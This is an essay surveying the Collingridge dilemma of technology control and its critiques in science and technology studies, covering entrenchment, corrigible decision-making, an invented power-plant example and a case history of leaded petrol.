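# The Collingridge dilemma: critiques and reinterpretations in science and technology studies

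## What is the Collingridge dilemma, and how did Collingridge answer it?

The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, holds that changing a technology is cheap while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify the change. Once the harms are plain, the technology has spread, and changing it is expensive and slow. David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston, put the dilemma forward in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Researchers who study the governance of new technologies have cited it ever since and argued about it for nearly as long. Some dispute its assumptions, while others question whether ignorance is really the obstacle to controlling technology. Collingridge also proposed a way of living with the dilemma, which far fewer people quote.

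### The two horns

Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. People have to know that the technology has or will have such effects, and they have to be able to change it to avoid them. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people could change the technology but don't know what its unwanted effects will be, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

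He always called this a dilemma but never wrote it out as a formal argument. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did it for him, roughly like this:

- Anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react to them as they appear.
- Prediction fails, because early forecasts are unreliable (the first horn).
- Reaction fails, because the technology has become rigid by then (the second horn).
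- So the attempt at control fails either way.

Croy's reconstruction is slightly stronger than the original because it rules out any case where control works, whereas Collingridge wrote that control is difficult and often impossible. A single example of a government controlling a technology in time would therefore refute Croy's version but barely weaken Collingridge's claim.

Collingridge used the car as one example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design of cars or the rules for using them, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the drain on oil reserves. Today the damage is well known, but the design and the rules are hard to change.

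Collingridge also used the example of the Green Revolution, the drive in the 1950s and 1960s to raise farm yields with new technology, above all in developing countries. As Ribeiro, Shapira and colleagues (2020) recount in *Considering the dilemma of societal alignment*, he compared it with the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the moon landings. All three met their technical goals, but the Green Revolution also had a social goal, to improve the nutrition and well-being of the poorest, and Collingridge judged it a total failure in that respect. Food and protein output rose, but the benefits went mostly to farmers who could get credit, more land, machinery and extra labour, and hardly any of the very poor were among them. On his account, the planners meant to help but did not understand how their products would interact with the society that adopted them.

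"Total failure" is a harsh verdict on a programme that, as Collingridge agreed, produced more food. The case mainly supports the first horn of the dilemma, early ignorance, because it shows that planners missed a consequence that mattered to them. It provides little evidence about whether correcting the problem later had to be slow and expensive. For that, Collingridge needed to explain why technologies become hard to change.

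### Entrenchment

Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment, meaning that other technologies and institutions have come to depend on a technology, so changing it means changing them as well. A town that has moved its shops and hospital out to the ring road because most residents drive cannot do much about cars without also doing something about the shops and hospital. A glossary from ISSTI, the University of Edinburgh's institute for the study of science, technology and innovation, credits the term to Collingridge and lists several sources of entrenchment that reinforce one another, including supporting institutions and infrastructure, economic advantage, and shared judgements about the technology.

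As a technology spreads, it also gains people with a stake in keeping it. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that effects become visible only after firms have built a technology into products and sold them widely, and after people and institutions have adjusted their behaviour to it. Those same steps create groups that want the technology to stay. If that is right, the dilemma is more than bad luck with timing, because the spread that reveals a harm also builds resistance to removing it.

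Entrenchment may also start sooner than the story of the car suggests. *Governing Nanomaterials and Other Emergent Technologies*, from the STEPS Centre at the University of Sussex, describes investments, infrastructure, institutional commitments and consumer habits building up around a technology well before anyone adequately understands its effects. Bergen, writing about plans to bury nuclear waste deep underground, suggests that regulations, favoured methods of risk evaluation and familiar narratives could, in theory at least, lock a technology in before anyone has deployed it on any scale. In such cases the early period when the technology is easy to change would be short, and might end before most people had heard of it.

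### Giving up on prediction

Collingridge states the dilemma on page 19 of *The Social Control of Technology*. Immediately afterwards, he says he wants people to be able to change a technology even after it has matured and spread, so that they can remove or reduce its unwelcome effects. Much of the rest of the book is about how to do this. He used the dilemma to set up this practical problem, but a reader who knows only the famous sentence could easily mistake him for a pessimist about control.

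Collingridge did not try to solve the first horn of the dilemma. The traditional response to the dilemma, as Horner notes in a paper on computer ethics, is to try to forecast the unwanted effects. Collingridge thought this hopeless, and took his reasons from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove a theory true but can discover that it is false. Collingridge applied this idea to decisions. He called the view that a decision is rational only so far as the people making it can justify it "justificationist". He proposed instead a "fallibilist" view, which holds that any decision may turn out to be wrong, so it is sensible to choose in a way that allows the mistake to be found and corrected.

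Collingridge rejected Bayesian decision theory, which tells a chooser to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option and take the option with the highest total. He argued that with a new technology, the chooser cannot even list the outcomes. He called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to deciding under risk, where the outcomes and their odds are known. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, regard it as central to his thought that a single probability figure can hide ignorance that no calculation removes.

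### Keeping mistakes cheap

That leaves the second horn of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology late. If people cannot foresee their mistakes, they can still try to ensure that the mistakes will be easy to correct. Collingridge used a few terms to describe this approach.

A decision is *corrigible* to the degree that, if it is mistaken, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. Discovering mistakes requires what Collingridge called monitoring, a continuing search for error in a decision's actual consequences. He wanted entrenched technologies monitored as well as new ones.

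The *control cost* of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. (Collingridge's usage varies a little. When he writes on page 38 of paying for corrigibility with "high control costs", he seems to mean the cost of staying flexible.) When nobody knows the control cost in advance, options with low fixed costs are preferable, because less money is lost if they have to be abandoned.

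A choice is *insensitive to error* when people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and the final result is nearly as good as if they had chosen correctly from the start.

Collingridge treated making correctable decisions, choosing controllable systems and keeping options open as the same policy. In practice, this meant developing several technical options in parallel to avoid depending on any one, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. He also wrote a good deal about how experts, competition and scale hinder correction.

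Croy's application of the idea to educational software shows that a choice's corrigibility depends on more than its size. Developers in the 1990s could build programs that took over a teacher's decisions, such as evaluating students' work, or programs that gave the teacher better information for making them. Croy judged the advisory programs more corrigible because human teachers adapt quickly to unfamiliar students and situations, while the software of the time did not.

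A corrigible decision can also become harder to correct over time. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has proposed that operators of underground waste repositories keep the ability to retrieve the waste, possibly for up to a century. Bergen points out that retrieval becomes harder as workers seal in the packages and backfill the site, and nearly impossible once the repository closes. Yet some of the reasons for wanting to retrieve the waste, such as a repository that performs worse than expected, become more pressing over the same period. Bergen counts a technology as reversible only if people can both stop its further spread and undo its bad effects. By that standard, a ban on new installations may achieve only half of what Collingridge wanted.

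### An invented example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a town must plan for future electricity demand. It can build one large plant for 1,000, committing the whole sum now, or up to ten small plants costing 120 each, ordering them one by one as demand grows. The town will need all ten small plants if demand reaches the forecast, but only five if demand reaches half that level.

| | One large plant | Small plants | Extra cost of the wrong choice |
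|---|---|---|---|
| Demand as forecast | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 (for choosing small) |
| Demand half the forecast | 1,000 | 600 | 400 (for choosing large) |

A Bayesian would ask for the probability, *p*, of low demand. The small plants cost on average 1,200(1 − *p*) + 600*p* = 1,200 − 600*p*, which is less than 1,000 when *p* is greater than one third. So the town should build small if it thinks low demand is more likely than that, and build large otherwise.

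Collingridge would have asked where *p* came from, since demand decades ahead depends on prices, habits and inventions that nobody in the town can list. He also worried that energy forecasts could fulfil themselves, a problem he called the hedging circle. Planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises as forecast. A town caught in this circle could therefore forecast demand accurately and still build the wrong thing.

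He would therefore have looked at the last column. If the town wrongly builds small, it pays 200 more than the best available result, or a fifth extra. If it wrongly builds large, it pays 400 more, or two thirds extra. With small plants, the town also learns about weak demand as it goes along and can stop ordering, whereas with the large plant it learns only after it has spent the money. The choice also affects how much the town loses if an unforeseen problem arises. If two small plants are running when a chemist finds that the design is poisoning the river, and the town has to abandon it, the town loses 240. With the large plant, it would lose 1,000. One can compare these losses without estimating how likely the poisoning was.

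It is less clear that the town can decide to build small without such a figure. If demand does reach the forecast, the town will have paid 200 for flexibility it never used, and it has to judge beforehand whether that is a fair price. Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money, which is limited, so deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how frequent and severe errors will be. Collingridge said nobody could make that kind of prediction. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course may be just as reasonable.

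Collingridge had a partial reply in *Critical Decision Making* (1982), where he argued that a system's flexibility can be judged from the system itself, without knowing how it will fare in its environment. The example partly supports him, since we don't need a forecast to see that a commitment of 120 is easier to abandon than one of 1,000. But this only ranks the options by flexibility. How much to sacrifice for the more flexible one still depends on the world outside the system, and Croy seems to be right about this. Croy more modestly proposes that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible, which requires some foresight, but less than a rule for every technology.

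The debate over Collingridge's dilemma and his answer has taken place mostly in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another, and in technology assessment (TA), the organised study of a technology's likely effects to inform decisions about it. More recently, the debate has moved into responsible innovation, a research and policy movement whose members want innovators to anticipate effects, include the public and respond to what they learn.

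## Are the dilemma's assumptions true, or is it overstated?

People cite the dilemma of control as either a strong or a weak claim. The strong claim is that it is always either too early or too late to control a technology. The weak claim is that knowledge of a technology's effects tends to grow while the technology tends to become harder to change. Croy's reconstruction amounts to the strong claim, while Collingridge's own wording is closer to the weak one.

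The weak claim is that people learn more about a technology's harms over time, while the technology becomes harder to change. The strong claim is that people never know enough to justify acting while they can still change the technology. The weak claim can be true even when the strong one is false. Suppose a technology's harms become clear enough to justify acting in year 5, and it stays easy enough to change until year 12. The weak claim is true throughout the twelve years, but control would work during the seven years between those two points.

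Collingridge would have had to say how early "early" is and how late "late" is to rule out a window between them in which a technology can be both understood and controlled. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that he is not very specific about either. They focus mainly on the assumptions that make the dilemma look inescapable. They find three, about timing, knowledge and power, and trace them to a linear theory of innovation, to classic philosophy of science combined with utilitarian ethics, and to a view of action in which outsiders such as politicians are the ones who act.

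Liebert and Schmidt compare the resulting outlook to that of an engineer describing a machine tool. The engineer watches the machine from outside, predicts what it will do and adjusts it, but is never part of it. They think this misdescribes how people relate to technology, and that Collingridge himself gives reasons to doubt it later in his book.

### Timing: a straight line from research to market

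Calling a technology young or old assumes that it develops along a path. According to Liebert and Schmidt, Collingridge relied on the linear model of innovation, in which research leads to a technology that then goes to market. He also assumed that the research stage is much easier to control than the market stage. The model leaves out chance, feedback loops, culture, politics, and the people and institutions that make the decisions.

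These are fair complaints about the model, but they only partly weaken the dilemma. A technology can become entrenched even if it doesn't develop in a straight line, and Liebert and Schmidt themselves liken an entrenched technology to a train on a track. The complaints are stronger against the idea of a single early moment that passes for good. If designers return to the laboratory after users object, part of the technology goes back to an early stage of development.

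The history of pollution control provides better evidence against the second horn. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, reviews some forty years of it in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. Regulators often start cleaning up cars only after manufacturers have put millions of dirty ones on the road. People who want controls often lose at first, but their position tends to improve because a growing source of pollution is harder to dismiss as trivial and engineers demonstrate remedies that opponents had called impossible or ruinous.

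In these cases *C* falls and then rises again, at least in terms of politics and engineering. This is an objection to the weak claim as well as the strong one, but a limited one, since the cars polluted in the meantime and "slow and costly" would still be a reasonable description of what happened. Parson also grants that catching up counts as success only if nature does not collapse or change irreversibly while regulators are behind.

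Liebert and Schmidt questioned the dilemma's assumptions in 2010, but in *Ambivalences at the core of the scientific-technological dynamic* (2018) they come close to restating its second horn. They argue that the gap between basic research and technical development is closing, so that problems built in early take effect sooner and later attempts at correction can hardly succeed any more. This is their diagnosis of where research is heading, and they do not tally failed corrections to support it, so I would give more weight to Parson's cases for the technologies those cases cover.

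They may be older than the technologies Liebert and Schmidt have in mind, and Parson too expects the harder kinds of cases to become more common.

### Knowledge: what can people know early?

The knowledge assumption is that a technology can be judged only by forecasting its consequences. If nobody can foresee them early on, there is nothing to judge at that stage. Liebert and Schmidt reply that we can still judge what the research is for.

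Their argument depends on the idea of technoscience, research in which people do not separate understanding the world from intervening in it. Nordmann (2010), in *A forensics of wishing*, explains the idea by comparing two laboratories. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider built an apparatus to detect a particle, and they take great trouble to show that the apparatus did not create what they detected. For pharmacologists who make a substance that widens arteries, it would be pointless to work out how much of the effect is natural and how much is due to their own work.

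In research of the second kind, funders and scientists state a purpose when they set the agenda, well before there is a product to regulate. Other people can judge whether that purpose is a good one, and whether the proposed research could plausibly achieve it, without forecasting society thirty years ahead. So Liebert and Schmidt conclude that assessors can begin useful work while change is still easy.

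Schmidt (2022), in *Technology and the future*, gives a full account of how prospective technology assessment should work. Assessors start with the research itself, examining its purposes and trying to separate realistic potential from hype. They work with the scientists, engineers, politicians and programme managers who can change its direction. They also study the field's "technoscientific core", meaning the knowledge, experimental set-ups and devices it relies on.

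The assessors also need standards for judging a purpose, and Schmidt takes two from philosophy: Hans Jonas's duty to preserve the conditions of genuine human life, and Ernst Bloch's question about the future that people want to bring about. These can conflict, and Schmidt relies on open discussion to weigh them. He doesn't require the participants to agree, but he wants their decisions to be reversible, as Collingridge also advised.

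An obvious difficulty is that nobody intends unwanted effects. Schmidt answers that many new technologies are built from older ones, so people can often identify side effects early from what they already know. He gives the example of future nuclear reactors.

Parson supports this much better than Schmidt does. A new technology still burns fuel, uses materials and leaves waste, and chemists may understand these well even if the technology is unfamiliar. Parson argues that most of the major successes in environmental and safety regulation have been of this kind. In these cases *K* is high early on, so the first horn of the dilemma has little force.

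The dilemma has much more force when the mechanism of harm is new. Scientists worked out how car exhaust produces smog only in the 1950s, and how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) destroy ozone only in the 1970s. In both cases, people could already identify and measure the substances but didn't know what they did. Parson therefore expects an unfamiliar mechanism to be a better predictor of trouble than an unfamiliar technology. He also finds early knowledge weak when the harm depends on how people use a technology, as with smartphones and road safety.

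Asking about purposes would not have uncovered the damage to the ozone layer, though asking about the character of the chemicals might have helped a little. In their 2018 paper, Liebert and Schmidt propose sorting technologies by type before anyone has worked out the detailed chains of cause and effect. One of their warning signs is a substance that persists in the environment, such as CFCs. An assessor could have asked how long CFCs last without knowing anything about ozone. The answer would have been a reason for caution, but it would not have shown what the harm was, or that there was any, and a government would have found it hard to justify a ban on that basis.

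Schmidt tries out the method on synthetic biology, the attempt to design and build organisms. In 2010 the research entrepreneur Craig Venter suggested that synthetic cells could start a new industrial revolution, help replace oil and capture carbon dioxide. Critics accused him of playing God. Schmidt thinks both positions lead to deadlock and asks instead what the field is technically trying to do. He argues that it aims to harness self-organisation, and that if it succeeds, its products will be highly autonomous and their risks hard to assess. Liebert and Schmidt explain that self-organising systems pass through unstable phases in which a tiny push can have a large effect, so nobody can fully predict or control them.

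Synthetic biology, the main example offered for early assessment, thus gives good reasons to accept the dilemma's first horn, that a technology's consequences are hard to predict early on. The assessment is still useful, because a funder who knows that a line of research leads to unpredictable products can act before spending the money. But the funder has learned only what kind of ignorance to expect, not what the consequences will be. There is also a practical problem, because Parson lists synthetic biology among the labels that cover many activities with different risks, so a rule written for the label may apply to the wrong ones.

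Liebert and Schmidt say that Collingridge aimed to eliminate the dilemma, but they do not claim that their own proposal does so. They warn that people who took his criteria for controllable technology seriously might stop developing new technologies altogether.

### Power: who does the controlling?

The third assumption is that someone outside the technology controls it, typically a government with the central power to pass laws and issue directives. Liebert and Schmidt remark that Collingridge sometimes switches to the passive voice, which lets a writer discuss control without saying who has it. They prefer the term "shaping", in which many people, including researchers, can alter particular lines of research from within.

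Earlier critics made a similar charge. Genus and Stirling recount that Johnston (1984), among others, found Collingridge's view "externalist" because it separated technology too sharply from society. Collingridge replied in 1985 that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well". Genus and Stirling call this reply somewhat defensive. It also seems to miss the point, because a writer can describe institutions at length and still treat control as something imposed from outside.

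The charge fits Collingridge's famous sentence better than the rest of his work. Liebert and Schmidt acknowledge that he later argues against leaving decisions to either politicians or experts alone. Genus and Stirling point out that by 1992 he was describing trial-and-error learning among interest groups that share power and can each veto a decision, with no single outside controller.

People involved in developing a technology can act sooner than a legislature can, and Kiran (2012), another of the critics whom Genus and Stirling discuss, wants people from several disciplines to work out a technology's function and meaning while it is still in development. But these insiders don't know the future any better. The objection that insiders can exercise control therefore bears mostly on *C*, and only on the strong claim, since having more people who can change a technology may delay the point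 at which it becomes hard to change without preventing it.

Early experiments with recombinant DNA, in which biologists combined genetic material from different sources, are a good illustration. In the early 1970s some experts feared that a modified organism might spread catastrophically, others thought this implausible, and nobody could settle the matter in advance. Parson argues that control was nevertheless strong, because research depends on public funding and the researchers formed a small, well-connected group. They paused, assessed the risks and resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and the catastrophe did not happen. Parson admits that one could read this as good management or as luck.

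Parson's bolder claim is that civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the clearest case of the dilemma, has been operated with remarkable success. Engineers built in several layers of protection, a few competent organisations run the plants, and people fear an accident so much that hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. By his reckoning, even Chernobyl, with about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected from cancer, compares favourably with American coal-fired power stations, whose pollution killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone.

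These figures are about safety, whereas Collingridge's second horn is about whether a society can still change a technology once it depends on it. A nuclear industry could have an excellent safety record and still be extremely hard to replace. Parson's case shows that people can reduce the harm from an entrenched technology while it stays entrenched. This refutes the strong claim only if "control" means managing risks rather than being able to choose something else. Parson also excludes from the success story the disposal of high-level waste and the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, where precaution has been weaker.

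Exaggerating the second horn can also do harm. Liebert and Schmidt warn that the dilemma can encourage pessimism about control and so support technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course regardless of what society wants. Advocates of lightly regulated innovation worry instead that the dilemma serves as an argument for restricting technologies early in their development. Some people do use it that way, which is strange because, according to Collingridge's first horn, early regulators don't know what to restrict.

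### Is it really a dilemma?

Even some defenders of the Collingridge dilemma doubt its logic. David Guston, commenting in 2018 on a proposal by Ribeiro and colleagues, understood a dilemma as a choice between undesirable alternatives that cannot be reconciled. Ribeiro and colleagues quote him as conceding that Collingridge's is "not the soundest of all logical dilemmas", although he reaffirmed that it is a robust account of the problem.

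The dilemma does not prove that control must fail. Its two horns describe different times, so nobody faces both as options at the same moment, and Collingridge himself offers a third course, which is to act early to keep later change easy. The weak claim survives because it is a generalisation about how technologies develop rather than a logical argument, though it has exceptions of the sort Parson describes.

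Nordmann objects instead to the wish to solve the dilemma. People who look for the right moment to intervene want to know enough in the present about remote outcomes to turn side effects into intended results. He finds this very odd. People can act only in the present, which is a dilemma only in a rather trivial sense, if at all. In his view, those who treat it as an obstacle share the technoscientific conceit that the future is something to design.

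He considers the natural reply that, because people produce the future, they may ask when best to take control of it. He agrees that people produce the future, but argues that creating the conditions in which it will take place is different from steering what it will be like. Societies can still improve things by trying something, watching what happens and adjusting, which is close to Collingridge's own method.

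His position had changed little by 2018. Ribeiro and colleagues report that he called Collingridge's a "real dilemma" and thought talk of solving it hubristic, but allowed for tentative, experimental ways of fitting technology and society together. The Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, summarizes his alternative as "muddling through".

Prospective technology assessment seems clearly open to this criticism. Nordmann suggests that Liebert and Schmidt's proposal confirms his analysis. He notes that they distinguish controlling a technology from shaping it in softer, more participatory ways, but leaves open whether the distinction holds up. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he later names their method among those that may be trying to get ahead of events. He argues that assessors who focus on the future can miss the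 present. His example is fracking, an old idea that surprised policy makers who expected the latest science to decide where energy would come from.

The two sides largely agree, however, on how to assess purposes. Nordmann proposes a "forensics of wishing", which would examine the current hopes that drive research programmes without estimating how likely they are to come true. He also accepts learning from precedent. Pilots rehearse engine failure because engines have failed before, and he thinks the history of earlier drug-design programmes can help people judge new promises about delivering drugs to precise targets. Schmidt's argument from predecessor technologies is much the same.

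The criticism does apply to Schmidt's larger ambition, taken from Bloch, to work out a desired future and steer research towards it. It also applies to the risk that assessing a speculative technology adds weight to its promises. Nordmann suspects that this has been the main effect of assessments of nanomedicine, the medical use of extremely small structures. Schmidt wants assessors to separate such promises from realistic potential with the help of the scientists and programme managers involved. These people know the field best, but their funding may depend on the promises.

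## Is the obstacle ignorance or power?

The people who know most about a new technology are often those who hope to profit from it. They fund much of the research and choose many of the questions. They may therefore have caused some of the ignorance in the dilemma's first horn, and their efforts to protect an investment may cause some of the rigidity in the second. Genus and Stirling read Collingridge along these lines. They think he wanted to give influence over technology to people whom governments and firms usually leave out, and that most who cite him have missed this.

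### A famous sentence from neglected books

Genus and Stirling criticize the literature on responsible innovation, which grew very quickly. Genus and Iskandarova (2017), in *Responsible innovation*, found 269 publications with that term in the title up to the end of 2015, more than ninety per cent of them from 2011 or later. Genus and Stirling list about ten works on the subject that invoke the dilemma. Writers mostly use it to introduce the problem that nobody can foresee what a technology will do. Some then offer responsible innovation as the solution, arguing that researchers will reflect more on their work and consult the public sooner. A few discuss corrigibility, but hardly anyone goes further into what Collingridge wrote.

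Genus and Stirling think this makes it easy to avoid the question of which technologies to pursue. They say European Union policy tends to treat innovation as good in general. Officials start from what established firms and laboratories are already developing, then look for social problems it might solve. A public consultation on those terms can affect how a technology is introduced, but it has little effect on whether something else is funded instead. Advocates of responsible innovation ask innovators to respond to other people's concerns, but they say little about what happens when one side is much more powerful, as when a company and a residents' group both listen and reflect sincerely but the company can still build its plant.

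### Why mistakes last

Collingridge also gave other reasons why people fail to correct a technology. Genus and Stirling explain, for example, why energy planners find it hard to escape the hedging circle, in which high forecasts of demand become self-fulfilling. The planners define a mistake as failing to supply the demand they have forecast, so another large power station always looks safer than insulation or small local generators. Building too much hardly looks like a mistake, because demand rises to absorb the extra supply. Breaking the circle requires somebody to challenge what the planners count as a mistake.

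Collingridge thought that competition between firms, countries or regional blocs could discourage such challenges, though one might expect it to produce them. Once rivals all assume that a particular technology will prevail, they compete to perfect it, and fewer of them explore alternatives or question the assumption.

Collingridge was also suspicious of experts, who he thought tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and to serve the large organisations and governments that commissioned their work. Genus and Stirling describe several arrangements that, in his view, hide this bias: wealthy interests can buy more expertise than poor ones, a few researchers can dominate a field, and secrecy rules can shield important facts from criticism. He expected experts to disagree, and his remedy was to let them argue rather than to look for neutral ones. He saw nothing wrong with scientists advocating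 a policy, so long as others could argue back. That seems sensible, but it works only if the others can afford to do the research.

Collingridge also warned about scale. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, which he found in prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such projects may be economical when they work, but if they turn out to be mistakes, correcting them is slow and expensive, and society pays for it.

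Some of these obstacles support the power reading more than others. Bought expertise and secrecy plainly involve power. The hedging circle can operate among well-meaning planners who have nothing to gain from it, though it favours whoever owns the power stations. A dam would be hard to undo even for a government that faced no opposition.

### Answering for the process

Genus and Stirling begin the philosophical part of their argument with Collingridge's debt to Popper. If science advances because people can expose errors in a theory, then technology should improve when people outside a project can expose errors in it.

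The political part comes from Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, who described and defended incrementalism in 1959. In Lindblom's account, policy makers take small steps from where they are, and the groups likely to be affected keep adjusting to one another. He argued that this adjustment prevents the worst mistakes of central planning, and that the small steps can add up to a large change. Collingridge turned this into a rule against decisions that cannot be taken incrementally. He meant the rule for the "normal machinery of politics" and did not want a special procedure for technology.

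Genus and Stirling use these ideas to argue that innovators should answer for features of the innovation process that other people can inspect now, rather than for consequences. They call these features "Collingridge qualities" and list inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. If innovators were answerable only for consequences, they could always reply that nobody could have known, and the first horn of the dilemma implies that they would often be right.

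Suppose an agency wants to build an irrigation dam. Critics could ask questions that can be answered without predicting the harvest in thirty years' time, such as who took part in the decision, whether the agency has published its data and which other schemes it has funded. Other such questions are whether the agency can build the dam in stages, alter the design later and eventually remove it.

This is a good way to make the first horn matter less, but some hard judgements remain. A project could do well on all six qualities and still cause serious harm. The qualities can also conflict, as Genus and Stirling acknowledge. Requiring more groups to agree before anything changes makes a decision more inclusive but probably harder to reverse.

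Genus and Stirling also criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide in advance who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence over far more powerful people. He mostly analyses cases in which the affected people were missing. Genus and Stirling add that later work on responsible innovation still struggles with both problems.

Climate change creates a further difficulty, because it seems to call for fast and sweeping change, while Collingridge recommended small steps. Genus and Stirling reply that small steps can add up to radical change, but they accept that a tension remains. The tension may be worse than they suggest, because the existing energy system is itself entrenched and its owners have good reason to welcome a rule that favours slow change.

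### Was Collingridge a technocrat?

Ribeiro, Bengtsson and colleagues (2018), in *Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment*, find Collingridge's work much less democratic. They object that he asked whether "we" can get technology to do what "we" want without making clear who "we" are. They propose a further dilemma, of "societal alignment", about how hard it is to match research and innovation to the needs and values of publics who want different things.

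One of their examples is the smart grid, an electricity network that may use remote controls and variable prices to change when people consume power. Project designers can come to treat householders as barriers to the technology. Some households can't change their routines, or can't afford the new equipment they would need to benefit from the prices, so the scheme may increase inequality. Planners could foresee this and still disagree about whether it was acceptable. More knowledge would not settle that disagreement, so the problem differs from the first horn of Collingridge's dilemma, which concerns a lack of knowledge.

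It is less clear whether this amounts to a dilemma. Ribeiro and colleagues use the word loosely, to mean a difficult situation. In a reply to critics, written in 2019 and posted in 2020, they come closer to naming two sides when they say that scientific creativity and societal control can each restrict the other.

Two of those critics, Jennifer Kuzma and Pat Roberts, had pointed to practical barriers, including distrust among the public, regulators and innovators, and advised scholars of responsible innovation to lower their expectations. Ribeiro and colleagues ask why the people seeking more democracy, rather than the innovation system, should have to change. That's a fair question, but it doesn't reduce the barriers Kuzma and Roberts identified.

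The 2018 paper mentions Genus and Stirling only in passing, as recent authors who took up the technical and timing problems Collingridge raised. This undersells their work, which is mainly about accountability. Both sets of authors want much the same thing and disagree mostly about whether Collingridge wanted it too.

Ribeiro and colleagues base their charge that Collingridge was technocratic on page 147 of *The Social Control of Technology*. He says there that the people monitoring a technology should work "with a minimum of secrecy" and come from "a range of backgrounds". But he also quotes the Council for Science and Society as saying that the control of advanced projects must depend on "the same principle as does science". Ribeiro and colleagues take this to mean that he left criticism to experts and decision-makers. Genus and Stirling rely instead on his later remark about interest groups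 with vetoes, on page 186 of *The Management of Scale* (1992).

Page 147 is weaker evidence than Ribeiro and colleagues suggest. For a follower of Popper, the principle on which science depends is open criticism, which in theory anyone can offer. Genus and Stirling also report that the 1980 book recommended public debate as a way of monitoring past decisions. The later passage still goes much further, because a government can ignore a critic but not a group with a veto.

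Collingridge probably went from wanting more people to criticise decisions to wanting more people to share in making them. The change may have begun by 1983, when he wrote about the normal machinery of politics. But the evidence is thin, because one passage is about monitoring a technology and the other is about choosing one, so he could have held both views all along.

The 1992 passage doesn't resolve the question about "we". A group needs some power to get a veto, so the people who were missing from the decision may still be missing. Vetoes protect companies as well as their neighbours, and a company that profits from an entrenched technology would want one.

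### Leaded petrol

Collingridge included lead in petrol among the harms of the car that nobody could have foreseen in 1908. That is true, but nobody was adding lead to petrol then. When a company began to do so in the 1920s, warnings came almost at once. Collingridge had reason to know the subject, because he supervised McEvoy's (1979) thesis at Aston on removing lead from petrol.

The additive was tetraethyl lead, which stops an engine from "knocking" when fuel ignites too early. General Motors' researchers first tried lead in 1921. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a European Environment Agency chapter by Needleman and Gee, dates the first warning to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked General Motors about the danger, its chemist Thomas Midgley replied that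 the company had considered the matter very seriously. He said it had no experimental data but was confident that the average street would have no detectable lead.

Workers at the plants making the additive then began to die, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. In the United States Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, calculated that someone spending ten hours in a busy street could inhale about half a milligram of lead. He cited an estimate that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard was not certain that the exhaust would poison anyone, but thought somebody should first prove it safe.

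Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati toxicologist who worked with the additive's maker, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who thought the additive was dangerous. He promised that sales would stop at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said that industry could not discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinions".

Kehoe's own evidence had problems. He put leaded petrol on the skin of guinea pigs and compared them with untreated animals, but found about as much lead in both groups. Dust from returned cans of the additive had apparently drifted into the room. Kehoe admitted that this spoiled the comparison, but thought it significant that none of the animals was clearly poisoned. Henderson thought the accident showed what to expect when people leave lead lying around.

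Sales paused while a committee studied 252 garage workers, drivers and others. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might change this conclusion and said the research must continue. According to Needleman and Gee, the Public Health Service never continued it, and for forty years Ethyl and General Motors funded and conducted all the studies of the additive. Kehoe ran the main laboratory, which Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont had started with $130,000. He found lead even in Mexican farmers living far from any industry, and concluded that such levels were natural and harmless.

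No one seriously challenged this until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the lead levels typical in modern people were not natural and were hundreds of times higher than those of their pre-industrial ancestors. He soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Genus and Stirling report that the domination of a field by a few experts is known as the "Kehoe problem".

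The early years of leaded petrol are hard to describe as a case of simple ignorance. Aub and Kehoe heard the same evidence and disagreed about who had to prove what. According to the dilemma's first horn, too little is known early on to justify control, but how much knowledge is enough depends on where a society puts the burden of proof. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, argues that Kehoe's standard led to voluntary self-regulation by the lead industry. Gaps in federal law also contributed. The Surgeon General told the conference that no federal statute gave his service authority over the additive, even if it proved harmful, and Henderson pointed out that the government would have had that authority if petrol were a food.

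The companies also obscured the alternatives. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car fuelled by a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol to an engineers' meeting and praised the fuel's performance, though he thought making enough of it would be expensive. By April 1925 he and his superior, Charles Kettering, were saying that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. *Ethyl lead gas history*, an article on the additive's origins, suggests as a motive that General Motors' researchers expected to make more money from lead.

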